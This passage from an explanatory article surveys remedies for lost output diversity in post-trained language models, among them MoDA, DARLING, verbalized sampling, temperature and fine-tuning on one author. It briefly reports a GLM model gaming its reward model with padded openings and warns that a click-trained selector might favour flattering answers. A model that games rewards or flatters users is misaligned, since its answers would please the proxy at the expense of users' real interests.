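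When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades and the original Qwen model gave about 18. The researchers also tried replacing the threshold with a weighted sum. A low weight on diversity added little variety, and weights 10 and 100 times as high made the model less accurate when it used the roles. In the DARLING experiments, however, adding the two scores worked almost as well as multiplying them once the team had put both on the same scale.

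MoDA's threshold did not prevent every loss of quality. In the version that reasons before answering, variety on NoveltyBench tripled but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. A model from the GLM family learned to begin its answers with needless phrases such as "As a model", because the reward model gave long answers higher scores. Deleting these openings raised its quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, still well below the 4.14 it had before training.

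More varied answers may also fit the request less well. When the researchers asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles gave six different books, including *The Great Gatsby*. But four of the titles contained the word "night", and some, such as the crime novel *The Night Fire*, are less obvious choices.

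*PRISM* (2026) likewise gives developers a way to get varied outputs when they sample from a model. In its maths and coding experiments, models that started reinforcement learning with this ability kept producing varied outputs, whereas variety collapsed in models with standard fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning on one author

Of these remedies, changing the training data has the best evidence from human readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers with graduate training in creative writing to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same from instructions and examples. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works. Then 28 of the trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 other college-educated people compared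 human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

The paper reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, and with only two passages to choose from, that is the square of the ordinary odds. The experts' ratio of 1.87 for quality after fine-tuning therefore means odds of 1.37 to 1, or a 58 per cent chance of choosing the AI passage. The table converts all the ratios this way.

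| Readers and question | AI passage chosen, prompting only (%) | AI passage chosen, after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 27 | 58 |
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 29 | 74 |
| Other readers, writing quality | 57 | 70 |
| Other readers, closeness to the author's style | 51 | 80 |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference on quality. The new preference is unlikely to be chance, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 63 per cent. The other readers already liked the prompted AI passages, so a developer who had asked only them would have seen no problem to fix. Fine-tuning also removed many of the signs of AI writing, such as clichés. A leading detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones.

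Training a model on an author's work and generating enough text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, and the results were no better for authors with more published text. The authors themselves may lose more than that. Dozens of lawsuits concern the use of books to train models, and the study presents its results as evidence that such models could harm the market for the originals. Because the human writers were also imitating these authors, the study does not show that readers would prefer the AI text to the authors' own work.

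Readers also judged one pair of passages at a time, so the study doesn't show whether a fine-tuned model's stories resemble each other. The evidence that better data restores variety between answers comes from software measurements. Karouzos and colleagues found that variety partly recovered when Olmo 3 was trained on a wider range of sources. Skobelev and colleagues brought models close to human levels of variety by fine-tuning them on enough human answers. With too few examples, fine-tuning can leave a model either too uniform or too varied.

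### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature counteracts sharpening by making the probabilities of possible next tokens more even. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. In the earlier example of three story endings, training had cubed the original probabilities. A temperature of 3 would restore them exactly if the software could apply it to whole endings, but it applies temperature to one token at a time.

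But temperature acts on every token, including those where only a few choices make sense. Suppose that at some point in a sentence, 10 tokens are acceptable and share 99.9 per cent of the probability, while 100,000 unacceptable tokens share the rest equally. The chance of drawing an unacceptable token is 0.1 per cent at a temperature of 1, 1.4 per cent at 1.2 and 18 per cent at 1.5. Even at 1.2, a text of a few hundred tokens would almost certainly contain a mistake.

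*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) analyses diversity using precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's output that could plausibly be real text, and recall is the share of real text that the model could plausibly produce. Raising the temperature often increases recall at first, but beyond some point recall falls, eventually below its starting level, because the output becomes garbled and doesn't cover any more of what people write. The paper recommends training for recall first, then lowering the temperature when precision matters. Training for recall improved it in most of the experiments.

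Experiments with real models also show that raising the temperature can lower quality. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the variety of its training data, and at that setting its text was less plausible than real text. Raising the temperature did not fix the repetition in the invented people either, because quality dropped sharply. Karouzos and colleagues also tried switching off the written-out reasoning in Olmo 3's Think versions. Accuracy fell by 18 to 32 percentage points on maths and programming tasks, but variety hardly recovered. They conclude that changes to sampling alone can't solve the problem.

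### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt rather than the temperature. It asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee, each with an estimated probability, and the software or the user picks one. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, while asking for a set with probabilities produces something closer to the range the model learned in pre-training. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for US states this way, its probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

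In creative writing, the method raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct prompting and improved human evaluation scores by 25.7 per cent. Users can get more unusual answers by asking only for those with a probability below, say, 10 per cent. The method needs no training and works with closed models. However, generating five answers to use one takes more time and money, and quality drops if the user asks for too many answers at once.

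Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers at once, on questions with many correct answers. For up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the possibilities with the plain request and 87 per cent with the closest verbalized version. A small Llama model did about equally well with both. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling had an advantage over plain lists in creative writing, which has no fixed set of answers, so the value of the probabilities may depend on the task.

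These results seem to contradict those of Karouzos and colleagues, but that study did not test verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling recovered 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity, which suggests that post-training had hidden much of the variety without erasing it. The third it did not recover supports Karouzos and colleagues' view that prompting alone is not enough. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, an earlier study of book reviews and code, also found simple changes to prompts and sampling insufficient.

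Someone naming a business may want to see hundreds of ideas before choosing. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that methods designed to produce a handful of answers start repeating themselves long before that person is ready to choose, and offers a new sampling method that keeps producing new ideas.

### Giving users a choice

A style setting adds an instruction such as "be playful" to the system prompt. It is easy to add and remove, and it lets some users choose brisk answers and others gentle ones. However, everyone who picks "playful" may get the same playful voice. The setting also works only if the model can still change its style, and one-sided training can weaken that ability. If the developer trains the style with a reward, it may also appear for users who didn't choose it, as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did.

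Personalisation goes further by learning from a user's past choices. Cai and Zheng suggest generating several answers and having a small model predict which one the user would pick. According to their theory, a set of four answers gives the best possible guarantee only if it includes every answer that more than a fifth of users like best. This approach therefore works only if training has preserved variety. The small model would also be a new proxy, and if it learned from clicks, it might start choosing the most flattering answer.

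### Which remedies have people confirmed?

Only fine-tuning on authors' work has strong support from blind human judgement, and it addresses style and quality more than variety. Verbalized sampling has some support from human ratings. The tests of DivPO, DARLING and MoDA relied on automatic scores, some of which overlap with the signals used in training.

| Remedy | Main judges of quality | Overlap between training and testing |
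|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one author | Expert and general readers | None |
| DivPO | A reward model | The same reward model helped to choose the training pairs |
| DARLING | LLM judges | Similar classifiers, trained on the same human labels, measured diversity in both |
| MoDA | Automatic benchmark scores | Distance between embeddings served as both reward and test |

This kind of overlap can exaggerate a remedy's benefit. On one set of open-ended requests, MoDA increased the distance between embeddings by 265 per cent, but a separately trained measure of diversity rose by only 18 per cent. The two scales differ, so the second figure doesn't prove that the first is inflated. Readers could check whether it is by comparing unlabelled sets of answers from the model before and after training.
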